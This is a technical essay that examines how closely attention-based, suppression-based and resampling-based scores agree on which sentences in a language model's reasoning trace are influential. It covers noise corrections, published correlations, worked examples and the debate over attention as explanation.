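Resampling the same trace twice gives two slightly different rankings, because each score comes from a limited number of random rollouts. The *reliability* of a score is the correlation between two such independent measurements. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of how irrelevant added text changes models' answers, gives the standard formula for its effect:

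observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

In a hypothetical case, two scores correlate at 0.22 and each has a reliability of 0.6. The square root of the product of their reliabilities is 0.6, so the true correlation is 0.22 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.37. With these reliabilities, even two scores that measured the same thing would correlate at only 0.6.

The formula is exact for the Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, if the errors in the two scores are independent of each other and of the true values. For rank correlations it is only approximate, as *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) notes. Noise hardly changes the rank of a sentence whose score is far above the rest, but it can reorder dozens of sentences with scores near zero.

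A researcher can estimate the reliability of a resampling score without new rollouts by splitting the 100 rollouts at each point into two sets of 50, scoring every sentence from each set, and correlating the results. Since half the rollouts give a noisier score, the *Spearman–Brown correction*, 2r/(1 + r), converts the correlation r between the halves into an estimate for the full set. A correlation of 0.43 between halves becomes a reliability of 0.60. Bogdan and colleagues mention the noise in resampling as one reason to regard their correlations as substantial. However, the split-half figure they report is for the ranking of attention heads, so it can't be used to correct for noise in the sentence scores.

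Attention scores have no sampling noise of this kind, since the same model reading the same trace gives the same weights. If the attention score has a reliability of 1 and the resampling score has a reliability of 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.22 corresponds to a true correlation of 0.28 instead of 0.37. An attention score could also agree with a resampling score better than the resampling score agrees with a repeat of itself. Something similar happened in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, where a model's predictions about how answers vary with ideology correlated at 0.47 with the answers of half the respondents, while the other half's answers correlated with the first half's at only 0.35.

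The same imbalance between a steady statistic and a noisy intervention appears in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (Basavaraj and Kumar, 2026). They measured a geometric property of each attention head, then removed the corresponding part of the head's output and recorded how much the model's predictions got worse. In three small models, the reliability of the property was above 0.99, while the reliability of the intervention's effect was 0.80, 0.42 and 0.53. In the model with the noisiest effects, the raw correlation between the two was 0.15, and their correction for noise raised it to 0.23. That correction is too large because it used the reliabilities of half-samples. Adjusting them to the full sample with the Spearman–Brown formula first would give about 0.19. In another of the models, the raw correlation was −0.03, which would stay close to zero after correcting for noise.

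*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of how small models represent truth, recommends always reporting the raw correlation next to the corrected one, because dividing by a low reliability magnifies any error. A corrected value above 1 shows that the formula's conditions do not hold. They fail, for example, when both scores are computed from the same random samples, because the shared errors inflate the correlation. Counterfactual importance and sentence-to-sentence importance come from the same rollouts, so a correlation between them needs particular care.

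When two measurements are both reliable, noise alone can't explain a low correlation between them. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, every model's pattern of changed answers had a reliability of at least 0.75 on one benchmark, yet the patterns of different models barely correlated. This is evidence that the models really differ.

### Two scores and a third yardstick

Two scores can agree because they share a flaw, such as a bias toward early sentences, so their correlation does not show that either is right. A method can also give consistent results across runs and still be wrong. Hwang and colleagues tested a version of SHAP that condenses its reference data into a few clusters, which made its output much more repeatable. But for one model, its top three features differed from those of a run on the full reference data by more than the baseline in 89 percent of comparisons, against 6 percent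 for ordinary random sampling.

The alternative is to judge both scores against something else. *MCIR* (2026), which proposes a feature attribution method, compares full rankings and top-k lists with each other. It separately compares perturbation curves, which test a ranking against the model's behavior by tracking the model's output as features are deleted or inserted.

The two kinds of check can give different results. If two scores each correlate at 0.5 with a reference score, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Both could track the reference fairly well while capturing entirely different parts of it, which would be a reason to combine them.

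The reference used to judge the scores must also measure what the scores are meant to measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between explanation methods is informative only when they compute the same quantity. Its protocol for investigating a disagreement starts by checking that both methods explain the same output in the same units. A reference that measures total effect, for example, could rate an accurate score of direct effect poorly.

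## How closely do the scores agree in published experiments?

Bogdan and colleagues published four correlations between their scores, all low. Each is a Spearman correlation computed within each of the twenty Qwen traces and then averaged.

| What they compared | One data point is | Mean rho (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head score and average effect on distant later sentences under resampling | a sentence | 0.22 (0.17 to 0.30), positive in 18 of 20 traces |
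| Receiver-head score and average effect on distant later sentences under attention suppression | a sentence | 0.19 (0.10 to 0.28) |
| Table of suppression effects and table of sentence-to-sentence importance | a pair of sentences | 0.20 (0.12 to 0.27), positive in 19 of 20 traces |
| The same two tables, only for pairs fewer than five sentences apart | a pair of sentences | 0.34 |

Attention agrees with each intervention about as well as the two interventions agree with each other. If the attention score were the only faulty one, the agreement between suppression and resampling should be much higher than 0.20. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the attention figures use one score per sentence, averaged over dozens of later sentences, which cancels some of the noise. The figure for the two interventions uses individual sentence pairs. The interventions might agree better if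 they were also compared using one score per sentence, but the researchers don't report that figure.

The positive correlation between the receiver-head and resampling scores is unlikely to be chance. If the scores were unrelated, 18 or more of 20 traces would have a positive correlation about once in 5,000 tries, though the true odds are somewhat less extreme because the traces come in pairs from ten problems. But the correlation is small. If both scores followed bell curves in a trace of 144 sentences, a rho of 0.22 would mean that the two top-ten lists shared about 1.4 sentences on average, against 0.7 for unrelated scores.

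The correlation also varies a lot from trace to trace. If the confidence intervals were calculated in the usual way, their widths imply a standard deviation of 0.14 to 0.19 across traces. The correlation between attention and suppression would then be negative in roughly one trace in six. On any one trace, the attention ranking may therefore predict the suppression ranking fairly well or not at all.

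The highest figure, 0.34, covers only pairs fewer than five sentences apart, which make up 566 of the 10,296 pairs in a trace of average length. The per-sentence scores leave out exactly these pairs.

Nearby pairs may also raise rho for the whole table. If all 566 of them outranked every distant pair in both tables, and the order were otherwise random, rho for the whole table would still be 0.16, only because influence fades with distance in both. The real tables surely don't separate nearby and distant pairs so cleanly, but rho for the distant pairs alone is probably below 0.20.

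### The final answer

All four correlations concern a sentence's effect on later sentences. The June 2025 version of the paper doesn't report a correlation between a sentence's receiver-head score and its counterfactual importance, which measures the sentence's effect on the final answer. It also doesn't report how many top-ranked sentences any two methods share.

Both omissions matter because people looking for the step that decided an answer care about the final answer and the top of the ranking. The researchers call sentences with outsized influence *thought anchors*, and they claim in the abstract of a later version that "specialized attention heads consistently attend from subsequent sentences to thought anchors". A rho over all sentences is a poor test of that claim, which is about the most influential ones.

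Anyone could calculate the missing figures. Bogdan and colleagues released their code and their rollouts, so only the attention weights are left to compute.

The base-16 trace gives some idea of what such a check might find. Sentence 13, which proposes converting the number to decimal, has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. The researchers give sentences 20, 34, 42, 46, 59 and 64 as examples of sentences that receive heavy attention through receiver heads, but not sentence 13. Of these examples, sentence 20 ("Let me compute each term") is the most closely related to sentence 13, because it starts the calculation that sentence 13 led to.

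The researchers also see overlap between attention and suppression in this trace. The strongest suppression links they name involve sentences 12, 32, 43, 46, 59, 65 and 66. Sentences 46 and 59 are also on the attention list, and 43 and 65 each come right after a sentence that is. But suppression shows that an earlier sentence affected 46 and 59, while heavy attention is supposed to mark sentences that affect others. None of the three sentences that affect others in these links (12, 32 and 43) is on the attention list. The list contains only examples, so a full ranking might show more agreement.

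### Types of sentence

The scores seem to agree much better on types of sentence than on single sentences. Plans and expressions of uncertainty score high on both receiver-head attention and counterfactual importance, while calculations and recalled facts score low on both.

Self-checking sentences such as "Let me verify" are an exception because they receive heavy attention but have lower counterfactual importance. This may be partly because most of them come in the second half of a trace, when less remains undecided. Position may also explain other differences between sentence types. Sentences that set up the problem come early and have moderately high counterfactual importance, while those that state the final answer come late and have the lowest of any type.

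The types seem to reflect differences in the model's internal activity. Bogdan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on that activity, and it recovered GPT-4o's label for 74 percent of the calculations and 79 percent of the expressions of uncertainty.

The two scores can agree on the averages for each sentence type even if they don't agree on individual sentences. Suppose each score averages one standard deviation higher for plans and expressions of uncertainty than for calculations and recalled facts, and the two scores are otherwise unrelated. Given how often each type occurs, they would correlate at only about 0.19 across those sentences. With a gap of half a standard deviation, the correlation would be 0.05.

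Agreement about sentence types could therefore account for much or very little of a correlation of 0.22, and the published figures don't show which. If it accounts for most of the correlation, attention scores help a reader find plans and doubts but not the particular plan that mattered. A language model that labels sentences by type could do the same without attention weights.

### The second model

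Bogdan and colleagues repeated the comparison by type on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Plans and expressions of uncertainty again had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts. They also received more attention, as did self-checks. The differences in attention looked smaller than in the Qwen model, but they were significant in all six statistical tests.

There are no suppression results for the Llama model, so half of the comparison between methods is missing. The researchers had the scores to correlate receiver-head attention with resampling for that model, but did not report the correlation. All four published correlations therefore come from one model and ten problems.

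Some findings about the receiver heads held for the Qwen model but not for the Llama model. The heads cluster in the later layers of the Qwen model, but the researchers saw no such trend in the Llama model. They also fed the Qwen traces to the base model, which lacks the reasoning training. The highest-ranked sentences received 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base model. The same test with the Llama model showed no difference.

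### Legal cases

In 2026, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz tried the methods on legal reasoning during a five-day project at ARENA, a training program in AI safety. They had Claude 4.5 Opus write 92 criminal cases with ambiguous evidence. In one, the police find 47 grams of cocaine in a man's apartment, and he says it was for his own use. A model then reasoned about each case and gave a verdict of guilty or innocent. Most of the analysis covers 18 cases in which the model gave each verdict three to seven times in ten attempts.

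The team scored each sentence by how much resampling it changed the verdict, then compared this score with the average attention the sentence received over the whole trace. The Pearson correlation was 0.23. Most pivotal sentences received below-average attention because the model attended most to recent text, whether or not it was important. Attention from the verdict sentence did not favor pivotal sentences either, except in a few hand-picked examples.

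This is closer to a correlation between attention and the effect on the final answer than anything in the original paper. But it is weak evidence about receiver heads, because the team averaged over ordinary attention, and the receiver-head score is designed to avoid the dilution this causes. The team found receiver heads in R1-Distill-Llama-8B but did not correlate those heads' scores with resampling.

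The samples were also small. The main resampling experiment used R1-Distill-Llama-70B, with 100 rollouts. The attention analysis seems to come from a much smaller Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which the team tested on five cases with ten rollouts. When both verdicts are equally likely, an estimate from ten rollouts has a standard error of 16 percentage points. The team acknowledge that the weak correlation may reflect too little data. The 0.23 and the original 0.22 measure different things, so their closeness doesn't show that the original result replicated.

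In the legal cases, the pivotal sentences mostly recalled facts, whereas in the mathematics problems they were mostly plans and expressions of uncertainty. JeaniceK and colleagues suspect that legal reasoning depends more on combining many facts and less on planning a sequence of steps. That's plausible, but recalled facts also made up much of both models' traces, so there were more sentences of that type that could be pivotal.

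In their version of suppression, the team deleted each sentence from R1-Distill-Llama-8B's input instead of blocking attention to it. Deletion also shifts the position of every later token. Sentences depended most on the one immediately before them. The team also found some longer links, including one from sentence 3 to sentence 19. The two share phrases such as "The prosecution says", so the link may come from the model copying earlier wording.

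JeaniceK and colleagues saw "very little overlap" between the sentences that scored highest on different measures. They contrast this with the original paper's correlation between resampling and suppression, which they call "high" although it was only 0.20 over all pairs and 0.34 for nearby ones.

Given the real figures, little visible overlap is roughly what we should expect. It's also hard to interpret, because the team calculated no correlations between these measures and used different models for resampling and deletion. The mismatch could come from the models as easily as from the methods.

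### Other follow-up experiments

Several other follow-ups repeat only the attention analysis from the original work, without the causal tests. *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* (2026) looks for receiver heads in two small models solving school arithmetic problems. The receiver heads are mostly in the later layers of the reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, while the few in the non-reasoning model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, are mostly in the early layers. The two models' traces may differ in length, which affects kurtosis.

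Even the location of the receiver heads in R1-Distill-Llama-8B is uncertain. JeaniceK and colleagues found them concentrated in roughly layers 19 to 31, but Bogdan and colleagues saw no trend toward later layers. The two groups used different tasks, which may explain the difference.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper about making reasoning traces less useful for training copies of a model, treats sentences with high receiver-head scores as thought anchors. Many of these sentences are plans or self-reflection, which matches the original attention results. But the paper labels sentences as influential based on their attention scores, so the match can't show that attention and influence go together.

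The blog post *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads* describes a more direct test, which switches off the receiver heads and measures counterfactual importance again. Importance doubled for plans and fell for calculations. If the receiver heads carried the influence of plans to later text, it should have fallen for plans. Switching off random heads also made plans more important, while the importance of every other type of step dropped to about zero. The experiment covers a single problem with 12 rollouts, too few to tell a real effect from noise.

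Low correlations with causal measures are also common for scores that aren't based on attention. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares a causal measure of chain-of-thought reasoning with three correlational measures, none of which uses attention weights. Across five models and three sets of questions, the average Spearman correlations range from 0.00 to 0.22, with a mean of about 0.10.

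### How much agreement is this?

Bogdan and colleagues see a "surprising degree of shared structure" across their three methods. They accept that 0.22 is a weak to moderate correlation, but stress that it is positive in nearly every trace. Their view is reasonable because the methods work so differently.

Noise also lowers the measured agreement. If a later sentence turns up in 10 to 50 percent of rollouts, the standard error of a sentence-to-sentence score is at least 4 to 7 percentage points. One link the researchers list for the page-number problem, from sentence 9 to sentence 32, has a strength of only 6 points.

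Even so, the methods could still mostly disagree. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* calls correlations of 0.0 to 0.2 "negligible", and the attention figures are at the top of that range. The correlation could be consistently positive across traces merely because both scores favor certain positions or types of sentence, and the published correlations control for neither.

Two of the lead researchers have since put more weight on resampling. Macar and colleagues object to drawing conclusions from a single trace, and their objection also applies to the receiver-head score and to suppression.

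The skeptical reading fits the numbers better, because noise can't plausibly hide a strong correlation. Attention scores have no sampling noise, so all the noise would have to come from resampling. For a true correlation of 0.8 to appear as 0.22, the resampling score would need a reliability of about 0.08, which would make it nearly useless. Even a true correlation of 0.5 would imply a reliability of only 0.19.

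## Do the scores answer the same question?

Noise alone can't account for correlations of about 0.2. If the methods work as intended but measure different things, they should sometimes disagree, and we should be able to predict where.

### Internal, distributional and local causes

Wei and colleagues sort the causal structure of a reasoning trace into three levels:

- **Internal mechanism:** how the network's representation of one step affects its representation of a later one.
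- **Distribution of traces:** how a step changes the range of steps and answers the model could go on to produce.
- **Local effects:** how the steps of one specific trace, such as the one a user sees, depend on each other.

Wei and colleagues place resampling at the level of distributions. The receiver-head score belongs with internal mechanisms, though it measures them without intervening. Attention suppression is harder to place. It seems local because it intervenes inside the network while keeping one text fixed, but Wei and colleagues argue that it isn't fully local, because it compares the model's whole prediction at each position instead of the probability of the text the model wrote.

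Suppose the model writes "so" at some position with a probability of 0.5, and the alternatives are "then" at 0.49 and "but" at 0.01. Blocking an earlier sentence leaves "so" at 0.5 and swaps the probabilities of the other two. The KL divergence is very large, at 1.87, even though blocking the sentence did not change the probability of "so", the word in the trace.

Even at the level of distributions, "total effect" can mean two things. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) resamples one action of an AI agent that acts in steps. In one version of the total effect, the agent makes every later decision with fresh randomness, and the effect is the average new outcome minus the original run's outcome. The other version reuses the original run's random draws.

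When scores are computed with fresh randomness, a step that cannot affect the outcome can get the same score as a decisive one, because the score includes chance effects from everything that came later. When the original random draws are reused, a step that cannot affect the outcome scores exactly zero, but in some runs a decisive step does too.

Bogdan and colleagues compare one set of fresh rollouts with another, which avoids the problem of fresh randomness. Chance affects both sets equally, so a sentence with no effect should score close to zero.

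### The predetermined step

In the base-16 trace, the model decides to convert 66666 to decimal. The conversion depends on working out that 6 × 65,536 is 393,216, and the model needs to reread that product to add up the terms. But if the researchers cut the trace just before the multiplication and resample, nearly every rollout will probably do the same multiplication, perhaps in other words or one sentence later, and continue as before. Resampling therefore gives the multiplication almost no credit. It credits the sentence that proposed the conversion, because the model could easily have done something else at that point.

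A step like the multiplication is *predetermined*. The answer needs it, but earlier text has made it almost certain to appear.

An older scoring method scores such calculations much higher. Researchers interrupt the model after a sentence and make it answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues did this by adding the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and sampling 100 answers at each sentence. The *forced-answer importance* of a sentence is the KL divergence between the distributions of answers just before and just after it.

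A model that has to answer at once can't carry out a plan, so a new plan hardly changes its forced answers. A finished calculation can change them completely, because the model can copy the result. Invented numbers for two sentences in a trace like the base-16 one show how far apart the scores can be:

| Sentence | Forced answers of 19, before and after | Forced-answer importance | Rollouts reaching 19, before and after | Resampling importance |
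|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to convert to decimal | 5%, 5% | 0 | 30%, 90% | 1.03 |
| Calculation that gives 19 | 5%, 95% | 2.65 | 98%, 99% | 0.004 |

Bogdan and colleagues found this kind of reversal in the Qwen traces. Calculations had the highest forced-answer importance, while plans and expressions of uncertainty had the highest counterfactual importance. Both measures used KL divergence on the same traces and model. They differed mainly in whether the model could continue reasoning after the cut, although counterfactual importance also filters the replacements by meaning.

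Both rankings can be right, because forced answers show how much of the solution the trace already contains, while rollouts show how much is still undecided. Bogdan and colleagues object to forced answers because a necessary sentence may always come late in the trace. Until it appears, every forced answer is wrong, so the method can't detect the importance of the earlier sentences that led to it.

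Du and colleagues describe an extreme case of predetermination. A strong model evaluates a logical expression of true and false values, and it gets the right result when resampled from any point. Working out one part of the expression is logically necessary, but that step scores zero under resampling. Du and colleagues don't consider this a flaw, because the step doesn't change what the model was already going to do.

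A sentence can also predict an answer almost perfectly while having almost no effect on it. In an experiment on screening job applicants, Macar and colleagues found that when the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" appeared, the answer was "no" 99 percent of the time. The sentence's causal effect was tiny because the earlier reasoning had already determined it.

How often the answer is predetermined depends on how reliable the model is. Du and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with and without its long reasoning mode. With the mode on, 61 percent of traces were more likely than not to end in the correct answer at every point from the first step onward. With it off, 24 percent were. When the model is very likely to succeed from the start, no step changes that likelihood much, so resampling scores are close to zero throughout. Attention weights still rank every step, so the correlation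 between the two sets of scores would be little more than noise, even if both methods worked perfectly.

If the argument is right, calculations should also matter more in a model that often gets them wrong. Some evidence supports this. In correct traces from the small model's reasoning mode, the steps that most often shifted the odds of the answer were calculations and expressions of uncertainty. In the much larger Qwen model in *Thought Anchors*, calculations ranked well below plans. But Du and colleagues split traces at blank lines and didn't filter replacements by meaning, so the difference may be due as much to the method as to the model.

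Resampling can also give a predetermined idea more credit with a slightly different measure. In the blackmail study by Macar and colleagues, all types of sentence had roughly equal counterfactual importance, but plans stood out on counterfactual++ importance, which counts only rollouts where the sentence's content never comes back. A predetermined calculation could also score higher on this measure, because the model would have to do without its result.

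### Why self-checks attract attention

Self-checking sentences receive heavy attention from receiver heads but have lower counterfactual importance. A sentence such as "Let me go through each step again" starts a check, and the model may attend to that sentence during the check. But if the check confirms the earlier result, the final answer stays the same.

In the trace about page numbers, doubts and checks can strongly affect later text. Sentence 64, in which the model remarks that the difference seems large, raises the probability of five later doubts and checks by 0.25 to 0.32 each. Sentence 83, which proposes a recheck of the hundreds place, raises the probability of a later check by 0.43. Although this recheck comes late, it also raises the probability of the sentence stating the final answer by 0.41.

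On average, checks seem to change few answers. In *First Try Matters* (2025), reasoning models' reflection after their first candidate answer took up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of all tokens but improved accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percent.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even less benefit in two open models. Checks after the answer led DeepSeek-R1 to correct five failed answers, all by changing the formatting. QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right ones to wrong.

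So both scores for self-checks could be accurate. The receiver-head score may reflect that later sentences do use a check, while counterfactual importance reflects how seldom that use changes the result.

*Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more efficiently, uses separate scores for this reason. One measures how strongly later reasoning depends on a step. The other measures how much a step raises the likelihood of the correct answer if the model answers immediately after it. Two steps can have similar scores on the first measure but opposite effects on correctness. The second score closely resembles forced-answer importance, however, so it probably also undervalues plans.

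Some self-checks matter even though their average importance is low, such as the one that uncovered the sign error in the geometry problem. Du and colleagues also found that, with the small model's reasoning mode off, self-checks were rare but among the step types that most often shifted the odds in correct traces.

### The base-16 trace

In this trace, the model starts with a quick method, five digits times four, which gives 20. It then converts the number to decimal, gets the correct answer of 19, and spends about thirty sentences resolving the conflict.

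The three methods pick out different sentences in this process. The table lists the ones that the researchers name:

| Sentence | What the model writes | Which method picks it out |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | It should check the answer of 20, perhaps for leading zeros | Suppression: affects 43 and 66 |
| 13 | It could convert the number to decimal | Resampling: highest counterfactual importance |
| 20 | "Let me compute each term" | Receiver heads |
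| 32 | The decimal value is 419,430 | Suppression: affects 46 and 59 |
| 34 | The formula for the number of binary digits | Receiver heads |
| 42 | It earlier thought the answer was 20 | Receiver heads |
| 43 | The new answer is 19 | Suppression: depends on 12, affects 65 |
| 46 | It should check its calculations | Receiver heads; suppression: depends on 32 |
| 59 | "That seems correct" | Receiver heads; suppression: depends on 32 |
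| 64 | The quick method gave 20 | Receiver heads |
| 65 | Why is there a difference? | Suppression: depends on 43 |
| 66 | Perhaps leading zeros don't count | Suppression: depends on 12 |

No sentence appears under all three methods. Sentence 13 is the clearest example. The expected accuracy of rollouts falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13. Of the five replacements the researchers list, only the two about converting the whole number led to the right answer. Bogdan and Macar say sentence 13 determines the content of everything after it.

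Yet Bogdan and colleagues name no strong suppression link from sentence 13. We should expect this if its influence is almost entirely indirect. In sentence 14 the model agrees to try the approach, and sentence 15 begins "So, to convert 66666 to decimal". Once those sentences are written, the model has little reason to attend to sentence 13 itself. They also point out that forcing the model to answer early doesn't reveal the role of sentence 13. Right after that sentence, the model has a new plan but hasn't converted anything.

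Sentence 32 is closer to the opposite case. It completes a calculation that was very likely to appear once the model chose to convert the number, so by the predetermined-step argument, resampling should give it little credit. Sentence 59 confirms the same value after a recalculation, so it would be expected to depend directly on sentence 32.

The strength of this link is still a little surprising, because sentences 33, 35 and 39 repeat the number, and such repetition often hides a step's role. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) changed or deleted single steps and kept the rest of the trace, and models could still recover the correct answer from the other steps.

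Sentence 12 is the first to mention a leading zero, and sentence 66, 54 sentences later, returns to that idea to explain the conflict. In between, the model mentions only the two answers and the decimal conversion. The idea could hardly have come from those sentences, so a large direct effect of sentence 12 on sentence 66 makes sense.

Receiver heads tend to mark sentences that open or close blocks of work. Sentence 20 opens the calculation of the terms, sentence 34 opens the conversion to a number of binary digits, and sentence 46 opens the recheck that sentence 59 closes. Bogdan and colleagues used these sentences to divide the trace into blocks, and the suppression links run between the blocks. Sentence 13 opens the first block of the conversion. The methods are therefore consistent with the same division of the trace, although they mostly pick out different sentences.

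However, one trace chosen as an illustration is weak evidence. The researchers name five links among the 2,701 possible pairs of its 74 sentences. Two of the sentences in those links are also among the six examples for receiver heads. Two lists of the same lengths drawn at random from the 74 sentences would share at least two about one time in ten. A reader who already knows how the model solved the problem can also make sense of many different sets of links.

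The predetermined-step argument also applies to only part of the trace. The model first reaches 19 in sentence 41, but rollouts don't settle fully on that answer until after sentence 73. The calculations may have been predetermined from sentence 13, but it was still unsettled whether the model would choose their result over its earlier answer. Some of the doubts and checks in the second half probably affected the outcome.

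### How much disagreement this explains

If suppression and resampling disagree because suppression targets direct effects and resampling targets total effects, they should agree better on sentences that are close together. Such sentences have less text between them for an indirect effect to pass through, and adjacent sentences have none. The published correlation fits this prediction. It is 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart (95 percent interval 0.27 to 0.40) and 0.20 for all pairs. Bogdan and colleagues offer the same explanation.

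But 0.34 is still low for pairs that have at most three sentences between them. Suppose that the total effect of one sentence on another is its direct effect plus an unrelated indirect effect. If both methods were exact, the correlation between their scores would be

correlation = 1 ÷ √(1 + variance of indirect effects ÷ variance of direct effects)

A correlation of 0.34 would require the indirect effects to have nearly eight times the variance of the direct ones. Even if noise reduced the reliability of the resampling scores to 0.5, the indirect effects would need more than three times the variance, which is hard to believe with so little text in between.

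The rise from 0.20 to 0.34 may also have other causes. Effects between nearby sentences are probably larger, so noise disturbs their ranking less. Influence also fades with distance, which may raise the correlation for these pairs, as it may for the whole table. A correlation for adjacent pairs alone would be a cleaner test, because no text lies between the two sentences to carry an indirect effect, but the researchers don't report one.

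The two methods also measure different things, whatever the distance between sentences. Resampling measures whether a later sentence appears anywhere in the rollout, while suppression measures how much the predictions change within a sentence that is already there. In sentence 46, "Wait, let me check my calculations again", the model mostly commits to checking at "Wait", and the words after it are fairly easy to predict. Suppression averages over every token in the sentence, so "Wait" counts no more than "my" or "again". This could lower the correlation even for adjacent sentences, and it may explain more of the gap than the distinction between direct and total effects.

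The difference between affecting later sentences and affecting the final answer explains the results for self-checks, but it can't explain any of the four published correlations. All four concern effects on later sentences, and self-checks do seem to have those effects. Self-checks are also a small group, making up only about 15 percent of the traces even when combined with sentences that summarize results.

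The distinction between direct and total effects doesn't explain the attention results either. A receiver head attends directly to the earlier sentence, so its score should track direct effects better than total ones, and therefore correlate more with suppression than with resampling. But the correlation is 0.19 with suppression and 0.22 with resampling, even though sampling noise should have lowered only the resampling correlation.

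The intervals overlap, so the figures don't show that attention matches resampling better. The receiver-head score also uses 64 heads, while suppression blocks all 1,920. Still, both concern how later text uses a sentence in one fixed trace, so a difference in what they measure can explain little of the gap between them.

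## When does attention give a wrong picture of influence?

Differences in what the attention and suppression scores measure explain little of their disagreement, so some of it may come from faults in the attention score.

### A weight is not a contribution

For each earlier token, an attention head computes a weight and a *value vector*, a list of numbers that holds the information the head can take from that position. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results, so a token with a large weight and a tiny value vector adds very little to the output.

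Suppose a head attends to only two tokens, and each value vector has two numbers:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Value vector | (0, 0.5) | (4, 0) |
| Weight × value vector | (0, 0.4) | (0.8, 0) |

The head's output is the sum, (0.8, 0.4). Most of it comes from B, although A has four times the weight. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, turn this into a score:

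contribution = weight × (length of value vector ÷ length of output) × cosine of the angle between the two

The contributions to one output always add up to 1. Here A contributes 0.2 and B contributes 0.8, the reverse of their weights.

The direction of a value vector can matter as much as its size. If A's value vector were (−0.5, 0), it would point the opposite way from B's, and the output would shrink to (0.4, 0). A's contribution would be −1 and B's would be 2, so A would cancel half of what B supplies, but the attention weights would still be 0.8 and 0.2.

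Cunningham and Cirone checked how well attention weights predict contributions in Llama-3.1-8B, the model that DeepSeek trained further to make R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For tokens after the first, the weight alone accounted for 45 percent of the variance in contributions, and weight and direction together accounted for 83 percent. For the first token, the weight alone accounted for only 8 percent.

They also tested which score best finds the tokens a model needs. They gave each token its average score over all later positions, which is almost the same calculation as the vertical-attention score. Then they set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. Across four models and two sets of text, ranking by raw weights did worst and ranking by contributions did best. This is direct evidence against using raw weights in a column average.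 However, the texts had at most 512 tokens, about an eighth of the length of the traces in *Thought Anchors*, and the test ranked tokens rather than sentences.

A contribution is still not the same as influence, because it describes only one layer's output, which later layers may not use or other heads may cancel. *Thought Anchors* computes its score from attention weights alone, so the score doesn't reflect what a head passes on or what happens to that output afterward.

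*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out that attention weights also don't capture interactions between parts of the input. In the base-16 trace, sentences 32 and 33 both give the decimal value 419,430. A later sentence might attend heavily to both, yet blocking just one could change very little, because the other still supplies the number.

### The dispute of 2019 and 2020

The debate about attention weights predates reasoning models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared the attention weights of language-processing models with gradient-based scores, which measure how sensitive a prediction is to small changes in each input word, and found that the two were often uncorrelated. They also found very different sets of weights that led to the same prediction, and concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

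Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), they tried to train models to reach the same predictions with different attention weights, and found that this was difficult and depended on the task. They also found that on some datasets, models with all weights fixed at the same value did about as well as models with learned weights. Attention can't explain much on a task that doesn't need it, so those datasets are poor evidence for either side.

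*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) fairly describes the reply as weakening the claim that attention is not explanation without showing that it is.

The most relevant result for reasoning traces may be Serrano and Smith's, also from 2019. According to the survey, they found that the tokens with the highest attention weights generally influenced the output more than those with the lowest, but that ranking tokens by weight was a poor way to find the smallest set whose removal would change the model's decision. Similarly, a rho of about 0.2 means that attention gives some information about how sentences rank by influence but does not reliably identify the decisive ones.

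In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector. Cunningham and Cirone added direction, and in their removal tests this version did better than the one with length alone.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against using attention as an explanation are incorrect. They isolate the part of the attention weights that can affect the output, and report that this part has a causal role in the model's predictions. Because they defend a filtered version of attention, their work supports raw weights only indirectly.

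The models in the 2019 papers mostly had a single layer of attention over a short text, while R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 48 layers, so the old results don't settle the question for reasoning models. Recent papers tend to claim only that attention is a useful predictor. *ThoughtFold* (2026), which trains models to write shorter traces, uses attention from the final answer to choose steps that might be unnecessary. It then verifies those steps and does not assume that attention explains every dependency.

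### Position and length

Even if weights measured contributions perfectly, averaging them over a trace would favor some sentences for reasons unrelated to their importance.

Bogdan and colleagues illustrate how attention is diluted as the trace grows. By sentence 20, there might be two sentences that draw heavy attention, each getting half of it. By sentence 100, there might be ten, each getting a tenth. This favors sentence 20 over sentence 100, because sentence 20 had few competitors early on. The tendency to attend to recent text has the opposite effect and favors late sentences.

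A simple calculation shows how large these effects could be. It uses a trace of 120 sentences of equal length, none of them special. The table gives the average share of attention that two of these sentences would receive from sentences at least four places later, under two assumptions about how each sentence divides its attention among all earlier ones.

| How attention is divided | Score of sentence 20 | Score of sentence 100 |
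|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| In inverse proportion to distance | 0.008 | 0.020 |

Sentence 20 scores almost twice as high as sentence 100 in the first case and less than half as high in the second. Both calculations skip the nearest sentences, but this removes neither bias. The two effects would roughly cancel for these two sentences at some intermediate rate of fading, but there is no reason to expect real heads to have that rate, and different heads may be biased in opposite directions.

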